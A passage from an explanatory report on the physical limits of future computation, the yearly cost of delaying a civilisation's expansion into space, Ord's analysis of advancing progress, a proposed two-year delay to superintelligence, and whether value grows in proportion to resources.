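Dividing their energy by the Landauer limit at the horizon's temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits. This is the most information a civilisation could ever process at home if every bit required that minimum energy. Computing in distant galaxies and sending back only the answers would avoid the losses in transit, but each outpost would have a limited time before it lost contact. Krauss and Starkman estimate that this arrangement could process about a sixth as much in total.

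They also used the figure to limit how long Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 months to two years, could hold. Starting from a single operation and doubling every 18 months, a civilisation would reach 1.35 × 10^120 after 399 doublings, or about 600 years. One that already performs 10^22 operations a second would take about 450 years. But it could not reach the limit this way, because the limit assumes a temperature that the universe will take over a trillion years to reach. At today's 2.7 K, the same energy allows only about 10^90 erasures, so the doublings would have to stop after about 300 years.

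The physicist Raphael Bousso argued in 2000 that a positive cosmological constant limits the entropy of everything any observer could ever see to a few times 10^122 bits. This limit is a quarter of the horizon's area, measured in Planck areas, the smallest units of area in quantum gravity. It is the amount of information needed to describe the region completely. It differs from the number of operations possible, because a civilisation can use the same bit many times.

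Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, if we count every physical change as a step in a computation.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 10^79 operations | Future computing on starlight, for a billion years per star (Arbital) |
| 10^120 operations | Everything the observable universe could have computed so far (Lloyd) |
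| 1.35 × 10^120 bits | All the information one civilisation could process at home in future, at the coldest possible temperature (Krauss and Starkman) |
| A few times 10^122 bits | The most information the region inside the horizon could contain (Bousso) |

The last three figures are close because each is a modest multiple of the same quantity, the square of the ratio of the Hubble time (about 14 billion years, roughly the age of the universe) to the Planck time (the shortest time with a clear physical meaning). That square is 7 × 10^121. The figures' agreement is therefore no evidence that any of them is a realistic target for engineers.

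### Waiting for a colder universe

The aestivation argument rests on the gap between 10^90 erasures today and 10^120 in the far future. The background radiation, now at 2.7 K, will cool below the glow of the horizon in a little over a trillion years. The Landauer limit will by then have fallen by a factor of 10^30. Sandberg and colleagues point out that turning the Earth's mass into energy and using it then would allow more erasures than burning the entire observable universe now.

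A civilisation shouldn't start computing while it waits, because the amount of computation a joule can power doubles only about every ten billion years, and this exponential growth puts nearly all the benefit at the end of the wait. A trillion-year wait is also short compared with the 10^34 years or more that matter is likely to last.

However, the full factor of 10^30 is very hard to achieve because a computer heats itself. Sandberg and colleagues calculate how much a civilisation the size of a supercluster, 50 million parsecs (about 160 million light-years) in radius, could compute with the ordinary matter it contains. The table below adds a computer at 2.7 K for comparison.

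| Working temperature | How long the energy lasts | Total erasures | Gain over 2.7 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K | depends on power | 10^85 | none |
| 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 10^33 years | 10^90 | 400,000 |
| 10^-8 K | 6 × 10^44 years | 10^93 | 300 million |
| near 10^-30 K | about 10^130 years | 10^115 | 10^30 |

The second row is for a civilisation that must finish computing before its protons decay. The paper prints a total of 10^80 for this row, but the power, duration and temperature it gives imply 10^90. The paper treats the design in the third row as more realistic, because below about 10^-8 K quantum effects replace heat as the main cause of errors. The famous factor applies only to the last row, where the whole civilisation performs one erasure every few hundred trillion years.

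Waiting would still be very worthwhile in the other cases. A civilisation with a deadline of 10^33 years would get 400,000 times as much computation by waiting about 180 billion years for the background to cool to its working temperature. But anyone who uses the factor of 10^30 to describe the future assumes that matter is stable for about 10^130 years and that nothing else goes wrong in that time.

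### Whether anyone needs to wait

Bennett and colleagues accept that the Landauer formula favours a colder universe but deny that a civilisation has to stay idle until the universe cools. They say the aestivation argument relies on the assumption that the store can supply any amount of work but can't absorb any entropy, so all the waste has to go into the background radiation. Real stores can absorb entropy, because the universe is full of things at different temperatures, and these can take up entropy until the differences disappear.

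Suppose a civilisation has a hot body and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasure of a random bit and move the bit's entropy into the cold body, without any energy leaving the civilisation's store. The civilisation could even trap some background radiation in an insulated box and put entropy there too.

Waiting does pay once everything the civilisation controls has reached one temperature. For a store with heat capacity C at temperature T_R, and a background at temperature T, the number of erasures available is

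N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

A civilisation might use each small temperature difference as it appears. If it let the store and the background equalise every time the background cooled by 1%, it would get a total of about a third of C/(k ln 2) erasures while the background cooled by a factor of 10^30. If it instead used the difference once, at the end, it would get 10^30 times C/(k ln 2). Small steps yield so little because the yield from each step is proportional to the square of the temperature difference.

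Much of the disagreement disappears if we calculate how many later erasures are lost by erasing a bit now. A store with energy U and entropy S will eventually be able to erase about U/(kT ln 2) − S/(k ln 2) bits, where T is the final temperature of the background. Erasing one bit now and keeping its entropy in the store raises S by k ln 2, which reduces the later total by exactly one. If the heat escapes into space instead, the store loses 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, which could have erased 10^30 bits later. A civilisation can therefore compute as early as it likes without reducing its overall total, provided it keeps its waste heat.

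Bennett and colleagues are therefore right that aestivation is a poor explanation for why we see no aliens. A patient civilisation would have good reason to be active, above all to stop stars from radiating heat into space. It would even want to gather matter that has already reached a uniform temperature, since any matter can help to enclose a new store.

Their objection affects the size of the total much less. Ordinary stores can't absorb anywhere near 10^115 bits. If all the energy in the supercluster example became radiation and filled the supercluster's own volume, it would hold only about 10^84 bits of entropy. Black holes could hold far more. Without them, nearly all the erasures in the last row of the table depend on waiting until the universe is very cold and releasing heat into it then.

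Both papers may overestimate the advantage of waiting. Bennett and colleagues doubt that it would remain after realistically accounting for insulation, the size of atoms and the slow exchange of heat with a nearly empty sky. They also mention that photons might have a tiny mass. Experiments rule out a mass above 10^-18 electronvolts, but a mass 17 orders of magnitude below that limit would already matter at 10^-31 K.

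### Reversible computing and its errors

All these totals are numbers of erasures, but a computer could in principle do almost everything without erasing. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to make any calculation reversible. The machine keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until its working memory is blank again. It needs to erase only to set up the input and record the output. The method takes extra memory and roughly twice as many steps.

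If nothing ever went wrong, energy would place almost no limit on such a machine. It could run through every state of its memory. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a supercluster has enough atoms to store about 10^69 bits, which gives 2^(10^69) states. Krauss and Starkman object that a machine that never erased anything would only reshuffle the same data, and that any new data from outside would permanently take up memory. They would hesitate to call that life.

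Errors are the more practical obstacle. When a stray jolt flips a bit, the machine can restore it only by moving the error into a blank bit. The blank bits fill up with random data, and the machine has to erase them before it can use them again.

Suppose one operation in 10^20 goes wrong. Recording which one takes about 66 bits, since 2^66 is about 10^20, and the irregular spacing of the errors raises the amount the machine has to erase to about 68 bits per error. That allows about 1.5 × 10^18 operations for each bit erased, so Krauss and Starkman's 1.35 × 10^120 bits would support around 2 × 10^138 operations. The total is still finite, but it depends on an error rate that nobody can predict.

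The machine can't push the cost to zero by running very slowly, either. Bennett and colleagues note that driving a computation forward creates a kind of friction, whose entropy cost per step falls in proportion to the time the step takes. Errors, however, accumulate with time. If each step takes time τ, the cost per step has the form

a/τ + bτ,

where a stands for friction and b for the rate of errors. The cheapest pace is τ = √(a/b), at a cost of 2√(ab). Cutting the error rate a hundredfold makes each step ten times cheaper but also ten times slower.

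The chance that heat flips a bit and causes an error falls exponentially as the temperature drops. But bits can also flip by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it doesn't have the energy to climb, and this happens at any temperature. Larger and heavier bits tunnel less, but a civilisation with a fixed amount of matter can make fewer of them. Sandberg and colleagues think a civilisation could make the error rate tiny, but never zero.

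### From gathering to computing

In an informal 2026 essay, Beren Millidge combined these ideas into a timetable. A civilisation sends probes to other galaxies at about nine-tenths of the speed of light. For the next 2 to 20 billion years, it beams energy home from the nearer galaxies and stores about 10^62 to 10^66 joules of it as antimatter or in the rotation of black holes. It then does as little as possible until the universe has cooled to between 10^-20 and 10^-30 K, and after that it computes very slowly until about 10^32 years from now. Millidge expects at least 10^100 erasures, and perhaps 10^110.

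The stages seem sensible, but the total doesn't fit the timetable. If a civilisation spends E joules over a time t and radiates the heat from a surface of radius r, its temperature is proportional to (E/(r²t))^(1/4), so the number of erasures is proportional to

E^(3/4) × t^(1/4) × r^(1/2).

A civilisation with a radiator as large as a supercluster and 10^32 years to use it could perform about 10^90 erasures with 10^62 joules, or about 10^93 with 10^66 joules. A radiator as wide as the event horizon would add only a factor of ten. With 10^66 joules and the supercluster-sized radiator, the civilisation would need about 10^60 years to reach 10^100 erasures and about 10^100 years to reach 10^110. Millidge says he is not a physicist and may have missed things, so his figures are best read as an estimate for a universe in which matter lasts far longer than it does in his timetable.

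Total computation also depends only weakly on time in this formula. A civilisation that lasts ten thousand times as long gets ten times as many erasures from the same energy, while one that collects ten thousand times as much energy in the same time gets a thousand times as many.

Totals of this kind give almost no indication of speed. The *Cognitive Kardashev Scale* paper (2026) gives its figures per second, following the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the power they use. At 2.7 K, a civilisation that used the Sun's whole output could erase about 10^49 bits a second, and one that used a large galaxy's output could erase about 10^60. A civilisation that performed one erasure every few hundred trillion years would rank near zero on this measure. But given the energy of the same supercluster, a civilisation working at the galactic rate would finish after about 10^17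 years with 10^85 erasures, while the slow one would eventually reach 10^115.

### If dark energy is not constant

The fixed temperature, the horizon and the limit of 10^120 all depend on the assumption that dark energy never changes. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. When the universe expands by a factor a, the density of dark energy is multiplied by a^(−3(1+w)). A cosmological constant has w = −1, so its density stays the same. If w is greater than −1, dark energy thins out, and if it stays above −1/3, it no longer speeds up the expansion.

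There is some evidence that dark energy changes over time. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported that its data fitted weakening dark energy better than constant dark energy. When the team combined its data with measurements of the cosmic background radiation, the preference for weakening was 3.1 standard deviations. Adding observations of supernovae gave between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on which collection the team used. Physicists usually require five before they claim a discovery, and a later recalibration of the supernovae behind the highest value lowered it to about 3.2.

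We can infer little about the distant future from the measurements in any case. The DESI team fitted the formula w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today. The formula is a convenient summary of the past. If it continued to hold with the values from the strongest combination, roughly −0.75 and −0.86, w would rise above −1/3 by the time distances had grown by half, so the acceleration would end and no permanent horizon would form. But if it held for ever, w would grow without limit, which nobody expects.

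If dark energy weakens, some obstacles to Dyson's scheme disappear. Katherine Freese and William Kinney showed in 2003 that life could persist indefinitely in certain universes that accelerate forever, as long as a changing field, not a constant, drives the acceleration. In a universe whose size grows as a power of time, the horizon moves outwards and its temperature falls as 1/t. Dyson's society cools only as t^(−3/8), so it stays warmer than the horizon and never reaches a minimum temperature that would ruin the scheme. It would still need expandable memory and a working alarm clock.

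In the same year, John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik found a possible exception to the claim that any civilisation can collect only finite energy. If the universe has no cosmological constant and expands at slightly different rates in different directions, gravitational tides keep creating temperature differences, which a civilisation could use to process an infinite amount of information. In their argument about collecting energy, Krauss and Starkman considered matter, radiation and objects such as cosmic strings, but not this source. It is unclear whether anyone could build a machine to exploit such faint differences.

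Dark energy could also strengthen. If w is below −1, the horizon shrinks and grows warmer, so computing early is best. Krauss and Starkman calculate that at w = −1.2, outposts that compute locally could perform up to 10^10 times as much computation as a central store. If w stayed at that value, the expansion would tear everything apart in about 55 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues think it would still make sense to wait for part of that time, but no civilisation could wait the trillion years needed for the full factor of 10^30.

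## What a year of delay costs a civilisation

Christiano's loss rate of one part in 10 billion a year was a guess based on the age of the universe. We can improve on it by separately estimating each thing a civilisation loses by waiting, starting with the galaxies that the expansion of space carries out of reach.

### Galaxies and starlight

Travelling at the speed of light, humanity could still reach anything within 16.5 billion light-years. Relative to the galaxies, that boundary moves inwards by about one light-year every year. The volume inside it is proportional to the cube of its radius, so it shrinks each year by a fraction of 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10^-10. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies a year out of 20 billion. A rougher estimate of one galaxy lost a year, out of 1 to 10 billion, would put the rate between 10^-10 and 10^-9.

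The fraction of reachable galaxies lost each year hardly changes over time. In the distant future, the event horizon will stay about 17 billion light-years away, while the distances between unbound galaxies double every 12 billion years. Each doubling leaves an eighth as many galaxies inside the horizon, so the number halves every 4 billion years. The constant λ in the rule for waiting is therefore a good approximation until only the Local Group is left. A million years of delay loses 0.02% of the reachable galaxies by Ord's estimate, and a billion years loses about 20%.

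Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because what matters is the fraction lost. Ord adds that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. A third of that improvement would be enough, because the volume a civilisation can reach grows as the cube of its speed. A 1% gain in speed would make up for about 160 million years of delay.

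The galaxies lost each year are also the least useful. They lie at the edge of the reachable region, where a probe launched today would take an almost unlimited time to arrive, and settlers there could never send anything back. A single mind that has to bring its resources home can use only galaxies less than half as far away. The boundary of that smaller region moves inwards half as fast, so the fraction lost each year is about the same. If the practical limit is 5 billion light-years, that fraction is about 3 × 10^-10.

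If dark energy faded until the acceleration stopped for good, this part of λ would disappear.

A civilisation that waits also loses the energy that stars radiate in the meantime. The Sun turns about 7 × 10^-14 of its mass into light each year. How much this loss matters depends on how the civilisation will eventually get its energy. Ord notes that matter spiralling into a black hole can give off 5.7% of its mass as light, compared with less than 0.1% for a star over its whole life. For a civilisation that could use black holes, a year of wasted sunlight is about a trillionth of the energy the Sun could yield, which adds less than 1% to λ.

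A civilisation that could use only starlight would lose more from each year of delay. The Sun will burn steadily for about another five billion years, so each year of delay wastes about one five-billionth of its remaining light. This is roughly equal to the fraction lost to the horizon, and adding the two gives a λ of about 4 × 10^-10 for Sun-like stars. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years and waste a far smaller share each year.

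### Rival civilisations

Other civilisations might take galaxies long before the expansion of space puts them out of our reach. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models how crowded the universe will become. In the model, evolution has to get through several "hard steps" to produce a species like ours, each so unlikely that it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T grows as T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance.

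Most advanced life should therefore appear in the distant future, on planets around long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of it would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They explain our early arrival by supposing that "loud" civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the space they control and stop new species like ours from arising there. If so, any species that sees no loud civilisations must have appeared early.

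The model has three parameters. The number of hard steps comes from the history of life on Earth, and the birth rate of loud civilisations comes from assuming that our own date is typical. The speed of expansion is inferred from the fact that we see no alien territory. If loud civilisations expanded slowly, we would probably see large altered regions in the sky, but one that expands at close to the speed of light arrives soon after it first becomes visible. On these estimates, loud civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe. Each will end up with between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

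We can infer a loss rate from the model using these figures, if we ignore the expansion of space. At Ord's galaxy density, 10^5 galaxies fill a sphere about 300 million light-years in radius, and 3 × 10^7 fill one of about 2 billion. Two civilisations expanding at the same speed meet where both arrive at the same moment, so if both expand at nearly the speed of light and we start a year late, the border moves half a light-year towards us. The fraction of our territory we lose is 1.5 divided by its radius in light-years, which is 5 × 10^-9 for the smaller sphere and 7.5 × 10^-10 for the larger.

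Rivals would therefore make λ 4 to 28 times as large as the horizon does. The loss to rivals replaces the loss to the horizon, because others would own the galaxies near the horizon anyway. A civilisation surrounded by rivals also has much less to lose. Even with the larger territory, it would lose only about a fortieth of a galaxy by delaying a year.

On the total view, a galaxy that goes to aliens is wasted only to the extent that they use it worse than we would, as with a future run by AIs. But someone who hopes to become a galaxy brain loses the whole galaxy, however well the aliens use it.

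The borders could be closer than Hanson and colleagues estimate if expanding civilisations are hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without leaving signs visible across galaxies, so an apparently empty sky would be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Ord describes how a patient civilisation could hide on purpose by settling each galaxy but delaying visible activity there until the light from it could no longer get ahead of the civilisation's frontier. Observers in other galaxies would notice nothing until the settlers arrived.

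Even so, rivals would have to be extremely close to change the argument. The border would have to be about 1,500 light-years away, well inside the Milky Way, for λ to reach 0.1%.

### Danger during the wait

A civilisation can also be destroyed while it waits. Let r be the chance of an existential catastrophe in each year of waiting, from causes other than the technology that people are delaying. The chance of surviving T years is then e^(−rT), and the expected value of waiting that long becomes

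V(T) = p(T) × S × e^(−(λ + r)T).

Here p(T) covers only the danger of the launch itself. In the earlier version of the rule it covered every danger. Waiting now pays while

p'/p > λ + r.

Ord borrows two terms from Bostrom for these dangers. State risk builds up with every year humanity spends in a vulnerable condition, such as living on one planet within range of asteroids. Transition risk comes from taking a particular step, such as building the first superintelligence, no matter when humanity takes it. State risk belongs in r and transition risk in p(T).

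The natural part of r is small. Ord points out that humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries and that a typical mammal species lasts 10,000 centuries, which suggests that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century, or 10^-5 a year. But 10^-5 is about 55,000 times the yearly loss of galaxies to the horizon.

Human-made dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases are probably much larger, though nobody can measure them. A risk of 0.1% a year amounts to roughly a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe per century. That annual risk is more than five million times the horizon's share of λ, over a million times the loss to distant rivals, and 200,000 times the loss to the nearest rivals in the range that Hanson and colleagues give.

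The table below applies each rate to the earlier example, in which the chance of success starts at 80% and climbs slowly towards 90%. Each row uses only one rate, because the largest rate almost entirely determines the result.

| What the civilisation loses by waiting | Rate per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies to the event horizon | 1.8 × 10^-10 | 820 years |
| Territory to distant rivals | 7.5 × 10^-10 | 745 years |
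| Territory to nearer rivals | 5 × 10^-9 | 650 years |
| Its future, to natural extinction (upper bound) | 10^-5 | 270 years |
| Its future, to all background dangers at 0.1% | 10^-3 | 42 years |
| Its future, to all background dangers at 0.25% | 2.5 × 10^-3 | no wait |

On the total view, the best reason for haste is that something might destroy civilisation before it launches. The loss of galaxies receding beyond the horizon is almost irrelevant by comparison. This suggests that reducing the risk of destruction is a better use of effort than haste, because cutting a 0.1% risk by a tenth for a single year saves as much expected value as preventing 550,000 years of losses to the horizon.

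### Moving the whole curve

So far, this report has assumed that a delay only postpones the start of a valuable future. Toby Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, which Forethought published in 2024, examines what would happen if all progress, including progress in science, institutions and moral attitudes, came a year earlier. The earlier distinction between exogenous and endogenous ends comes from this paper.

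Ord sets out the mathematics in a companion essay, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. The curve v(t) represents the value of humanity's existence at each moment. If humanity lasts until time τ, the value of the whole future is the area under the curve from now until τ. The value per year is v₀ today and v_τ at the end.

To advance progress by a year, slide the curve one year to the left. Let A be the area under its first year and B the area under everything else up to τ. Without the advance, the future is worth A + B. With it, humanity skips A and goes straight to B. If the end has a fixed date, there is now a spare year before it, in which the curve continues. Call the area of that extra year C. The future is then worth B + C, and the gain is

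C − A ≈ v_τ − v₀.

A year's delay loses the same amount.

But if progress also brings the end forward by a year, the extra year never happens. The future is then worth only B, and the change is −A, or about −v₀, so a year's delay is slightly good.

The value gained by advancing civilisation a year doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts, except that a longer future might reach a higher level of value. The gain is therefore a smaller share of the whole when the future is longer. If civilisation spends most of its existence at a steady, high level of value, the share is about 1/τ, where τ is its lifespan in years. For a species that lasts a million years, Ord calculates that arriving a year sooner is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future, and he thinks the latter is much easier to achieve.

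Suppose we don't know which kind of end to expect, and we assign probability x to an end at a fixed date. The expected gain from advancing progress by a year is x × v_τ − v₀, where v_τ is the value of a final year and v₀ is the value of a present one. This is positive if x is greater than v₀/v_τ. In Ord's example, final years are ten times as good as present ones, so the probability of a fixed date only has to exceed 10%. He calls this a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

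Bostrom's lower figure of 10^23 biological people is more than ten trillion times the present population, so on the total view the required chance, x, could be less than one in ten trillion. This assumes that civilisation is still at full strength when it ends. If it declines as the stars go out, so that its last years are poorer than ours, bringing every stage forward loses value even if the end date is fixed. A temporary advance would do better, because it would bring the peak forward without hastening the decline. Ord notes that Bostrom had this kind of advance in mind in 2003.

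Unlike a one-time delay, a permanent slowdown keeps adding lost time until progress reaches its ceiling. If technological maturity takes a million years, as Sandberg and colleagues guess, slowing progress by 1% throughout would postpone it by about 10,000 years. On the horizon figure, that would lose about two millionths of the endowment. A policy meant to last a year or two could do more harm if nobody repealed it, though on the total view the harm from lost galaxies would still be small.

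### Objections to Ord's argument

One reader suggested that the present is worth skipping. If the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs all the good in human lives, and progress will eventually end factory farming, then v₀ is negative and losing a year of the present is a gain. Ord agreed that this could be right and that it fits his model, but pointed out that it is very different from the usual case for progress, whose supporters tend to think life today is good.

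Others argued that a society can't stand still because institutions decay and populations shrink, so a civilisation that stops advancing may fall back and become more vulnerable. Ord accepts that progress could be better than stagnation even if it also brings the end closer, but he says stability would justify faster growth only up to a point. For example, growth of 2% a year might be too slow for a stable society, while growth of 5% needs no encouragement.

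Another commenter asked about an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which moving quickly through a dangerous period can be safer than moving slowly. This challenge matters most because it concerns the state risk in r. If part of the danger comes from calendar time, reaching safety a year sooner avoids a year of that danger, even if every later danger also comes a year sooner. The advance then gains r times the value of the whole future and loses v₀. If the future is worth at least a million years like the present one, a state risk of just over one in a million a year would make the advance worthwhile.

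Ord accepts that an advance could be valuable again if it skipped some risk. But he doubts there is enough natural risk to make this a strong general argument, since progress seems to create larger dangers than it removes. Whether the argument works depends on whether the human-made dangers are mostly state risks, like a standing nuclear arsenal, or transition risks, which faster progress would only bring forward. Someone who thinks they are mostly transition risks should use a small r in the rule for waiting.

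A practical objection was that people can only advance particular technologies or institutions, not everything at once, so the value of uniform progress may never matter to a real decision. Ord replied that his paper covers this. If advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must, on average, be even worse. He thinks this might favour moral and institutional progress, and perhaps delays to some science and technology.

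The longest exchange was about whether the effects would last. Vasco Grilo argued that the benefits of any intervention fade within decades or centuries, so an advance made today could hardly cause a large loss millions of years from now. Ord answered that if humanity had reached its state of the year 1000 in 999 instead, we should expect the technology of 2025 to have arrived in 2024, because the date itself doesn't determine what life is like. Ord's argument is convincing if everything shifts at once, but Grilo is probably right about most real projects, which bring forward one discovery that others would soon have made.

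Another participant showed that randomness alone doesn't remove the effect. Suppose progress moves up and down unpredictably, and the yearly chance of extinction depends only on the level it has reached. A sudden jump to a higher level skips any good years humanity would have had on the way there, but doesn't change what is likely to happen afterwards. The jump therefore loses value if humanity was almost certain to reach that level anyway, but it may be a great improvement if humanity would probably have died out first.

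Ord also gives no extra weight to benefits that come sooner. A reader questioned this assumption in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*. Ord cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when a benefit would reach their children or future generations. If people feel this way about others, their impatience about their own lives is a poor guide to policy for the distant future.

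### When the end is an empty store

Ord counts running out of resources too early among the ways that progress brings a civilisation's end forward. His framework therefore applies to the two civilisations with equal stores of energy, though he does not draw the inference that follows.

If either civilisation starts a year earlier, it also finishes a year earlier. If the store doesn't leak, starting early therefore gains nothing and loses a year of ordinary life beforehand.

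If the store does leak, starting a year earlier saves what would have leaked in that year. The gain is then λ times the value of the future, minus v₀. For an endowment of unclaimed galaxies, that is about one part in 5.5 billion, however long the civilisation lasts.

How much a civilisation loses from a year of delay depends on how it uses its stars. If it lives on sunlight, it has to finish when the stars burn out, so each year it is late is a year of light it never gets back. If it takes the stars apart and stores the fuel, it can choose when to use it. Its urgent task is then to secure the resources, because delays before it gathers them reduce the total. Later delays need not, and it may want to wait for a colder universe before using what it has stored. Ord suggests that for such a civilisation we should plot resources gathered over time and convert them into value later.

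### An extra year or two

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two before AI reaches its most dangerous stage. Suppose the world delayed superintelligence by two years, and everything that depends on it, including settling space and curing ageing, also came two years late.

The table compares the losses the two-year delay would cause. The last column shows how far the delay would have to raise the chance of a successful launch, from 80%, to make up for each loss on its own.

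| Loss over two years | Share lost | Rise needed in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies beyond the event horizon | 3.6 × 10^-10 | 0.00000003 percentage points |
| The whole future, if background risk is 0.1% a year | 0.2% | 0.16 percentage points |
| Lives of people now alive | 1.5% | 1.2 percentage points |

A two-year delay would lose about six of 20 billion galaxies. Even if rivals were as close as the range from Hanson and colleagues allows, the loss would be only one part in 100 million. But at the present rate, about 124 million people would die during those two years, and the new medicine might have saved some of them.

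The background risk is the least certain of the three. If only natural dangers counted, a two-year delay would add a risk of at most 0.002%. At 1% a year, it would add about 2%, and the chance of success would have to rise by 1.6 points to compensate. The delay could also change the risk. If countries agreed to slow down, that might calm an arms race, but if only the most careful developers slowed down, someone more reckless could launch first.

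Amodei's proposal also differs from the uniform delay in Ord's model, because safety research, diplomacy and most other science could continue while the most advanced AI systems were delayed. On the total view, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, a two-year delay that raised the chance of success from 80% to 81% would gain about six times as much value as it lost. For people alive now, who would also face ordinary death during the delay, the chance would have to rise by about 1.4 percentage points, so a rise to 81% would fall slightly short. A rise to 82% would be enough by both measures.

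## Whether twice the computation is twice as valuable

The estimates of the loss from delay all assume that having 1% fewer galaxies makes a civilisation's future worth 1% less. Some people think value grows more slowly than resources, because needs can be satisfied and variety runs out. Others think it could grow faster, because a larger mind might get more value from each operation.

To compare these views, let C be the size of the endowment and suppose that the future it supports is worth C^k. If k is 1, value is proportional to resources, so doubling the endowment doubles the value. Doubling it multiplies the value by about 1.41 if k is 0.5 and by 4 if k is 2.

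*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines how much better one future is than another using gambles, with extinction valued at zero. A future is more than twice as good as an alternative if a 50–50 gamble between that future and extinction is better than having the alternative for certain.

### Proportional value

The best argument for setting k at 1 is that lives in distant galaxies don't affect each other. A happy life is just as good for the person living it whether or not there are a trillion others in galaxies that person will never see. If each life counts equally, a second galaxy full of such lives adds as much value as the first.

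This view is very demanding. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people live in the Solar System. On the proportional view, a 1 in 100,000 chance of the best possible future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of this utopia. Using Arbital's count of 4 × 10^20 stars, the gamble is at least 4 × 10^15 times as good. Many people find this conclusion fanatical, which is one of the main reasons to look for an alternative.

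Even if value is proportional to resources, some uses of computation may be far better than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. They suspect he was exaggerating, but they also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the best uses of computation are many times better than typical ones, a civilisation could lose more value by using its resources badly than by losing half of them.

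### Diminishing and bounded value

In everyday life, extra resources matter less the more a person already has. Bostrom observed in 2003 that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with much less money. A civilisation might similarly meet everyone's needs with a small part of its resources and find little worth doing with the rest.

The argument from variety works only if the differences between lives would stop mattering, as the differences between Peer's table legs did. Arbital's 10^79 operations would support about 3 × 10^52 human lives of a century each, but the number of possible states of one human brain has some 30 trillion digits, so the lives could all be different.

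Bostrom also pointed out that a view on which variety matters can still give much the same results as the proportional view, provided that a significant part of value adds up across lives. Suppose that variety is worth at most 1 and that each galaxy of happy lives adds a billionth to the total. Twenty billion galaxies would then add 20, and nearly all the value would come from the proportional part.

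Sandberg and Manheim (2021) make a stronger claim in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, arguing that physics sets an upper limit on value. Economic growth of 2% a year would multiply the world's output by 10^860 in 100,000 years, but in that time people could reach only the Milky Way. The matter within reach grows at most as the cube of time, so they conclude that exponential growth must eventually give way to much slower growth. They also argue that a finite region has finitely many possible states, so the best can be only finitely better than the worst.

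The limit on resources is a good reason to think that value is finite, but not that the second galaxy is worth less than the first. Value could be proportional to resources and still stop growing when they run out. A person who thinks returns diminish needs a moral argument as well as a physical one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill examine several moral views with an upper limit and find problems with all of them. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which is probably enormous and may contain many other civilisations, then humanity can change the total only slightly. Even a curve that levels off is almost straight over such a small change, so in practice value would again be proportional to humanity's resources.

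The limit might instead apply to the difference that humanity makes, in which case we have to decide how to combine good and bad things. Suppose we total them separately, apply the same limit to each and subtract the bad from the good. If a utopia around one star gets us halfway to the limit on good, then one star's worth of misery gets us halfway to the limit on bad. A civilisation that filled the whole endowment with happy lives would lose half its value if one part in 4 × 10^20 were miserable instead.

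We could avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit. But then a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness would cancel out, and adding one star's worth of utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a very good one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange. They conclude that on most plausible views, with or without a limit, only a narrow range of futures would be even half as good as the best one humanity could achieve.

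Their objections are strongest against views with a low limit. They apply less to a view that sets k at 0.5, which gives diminishing returns but no limit. On that view, the whole endowment is still worth about 141,000 times as much as one galaxy, compared with 20 billion times on the proportional view. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider unlimited value with diminishing returns less plausible than value with a limit, but it fits the common intuition that a galaxy of happy people is already an extraordinary success.

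### Larger minds and better experiences

Bostrom doubted in 2003 that greater mental powers must bring sharply diminishing benefits. Today, money can add only so much to the happiness of someone with a human brain, but advanced technology could turn resources into a larger brain and a longer life. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly quote Russell and Dostoevsky on their experiences of ecstasy, then note that the two men had very similar brains and that nobody knows how good the experiences of more powerful minds could be.

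Value can grow faster than computation only if larger minds get more value from each operation, which is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's. In the earlier comparison of one large mind with a thousand minds a tenth as wide, each of the large mind's thoughts used 10,000 times as much computation as a small mind's. Each would have to be more than 10,000 times as valuable for the large mind to be the better use of the matter.

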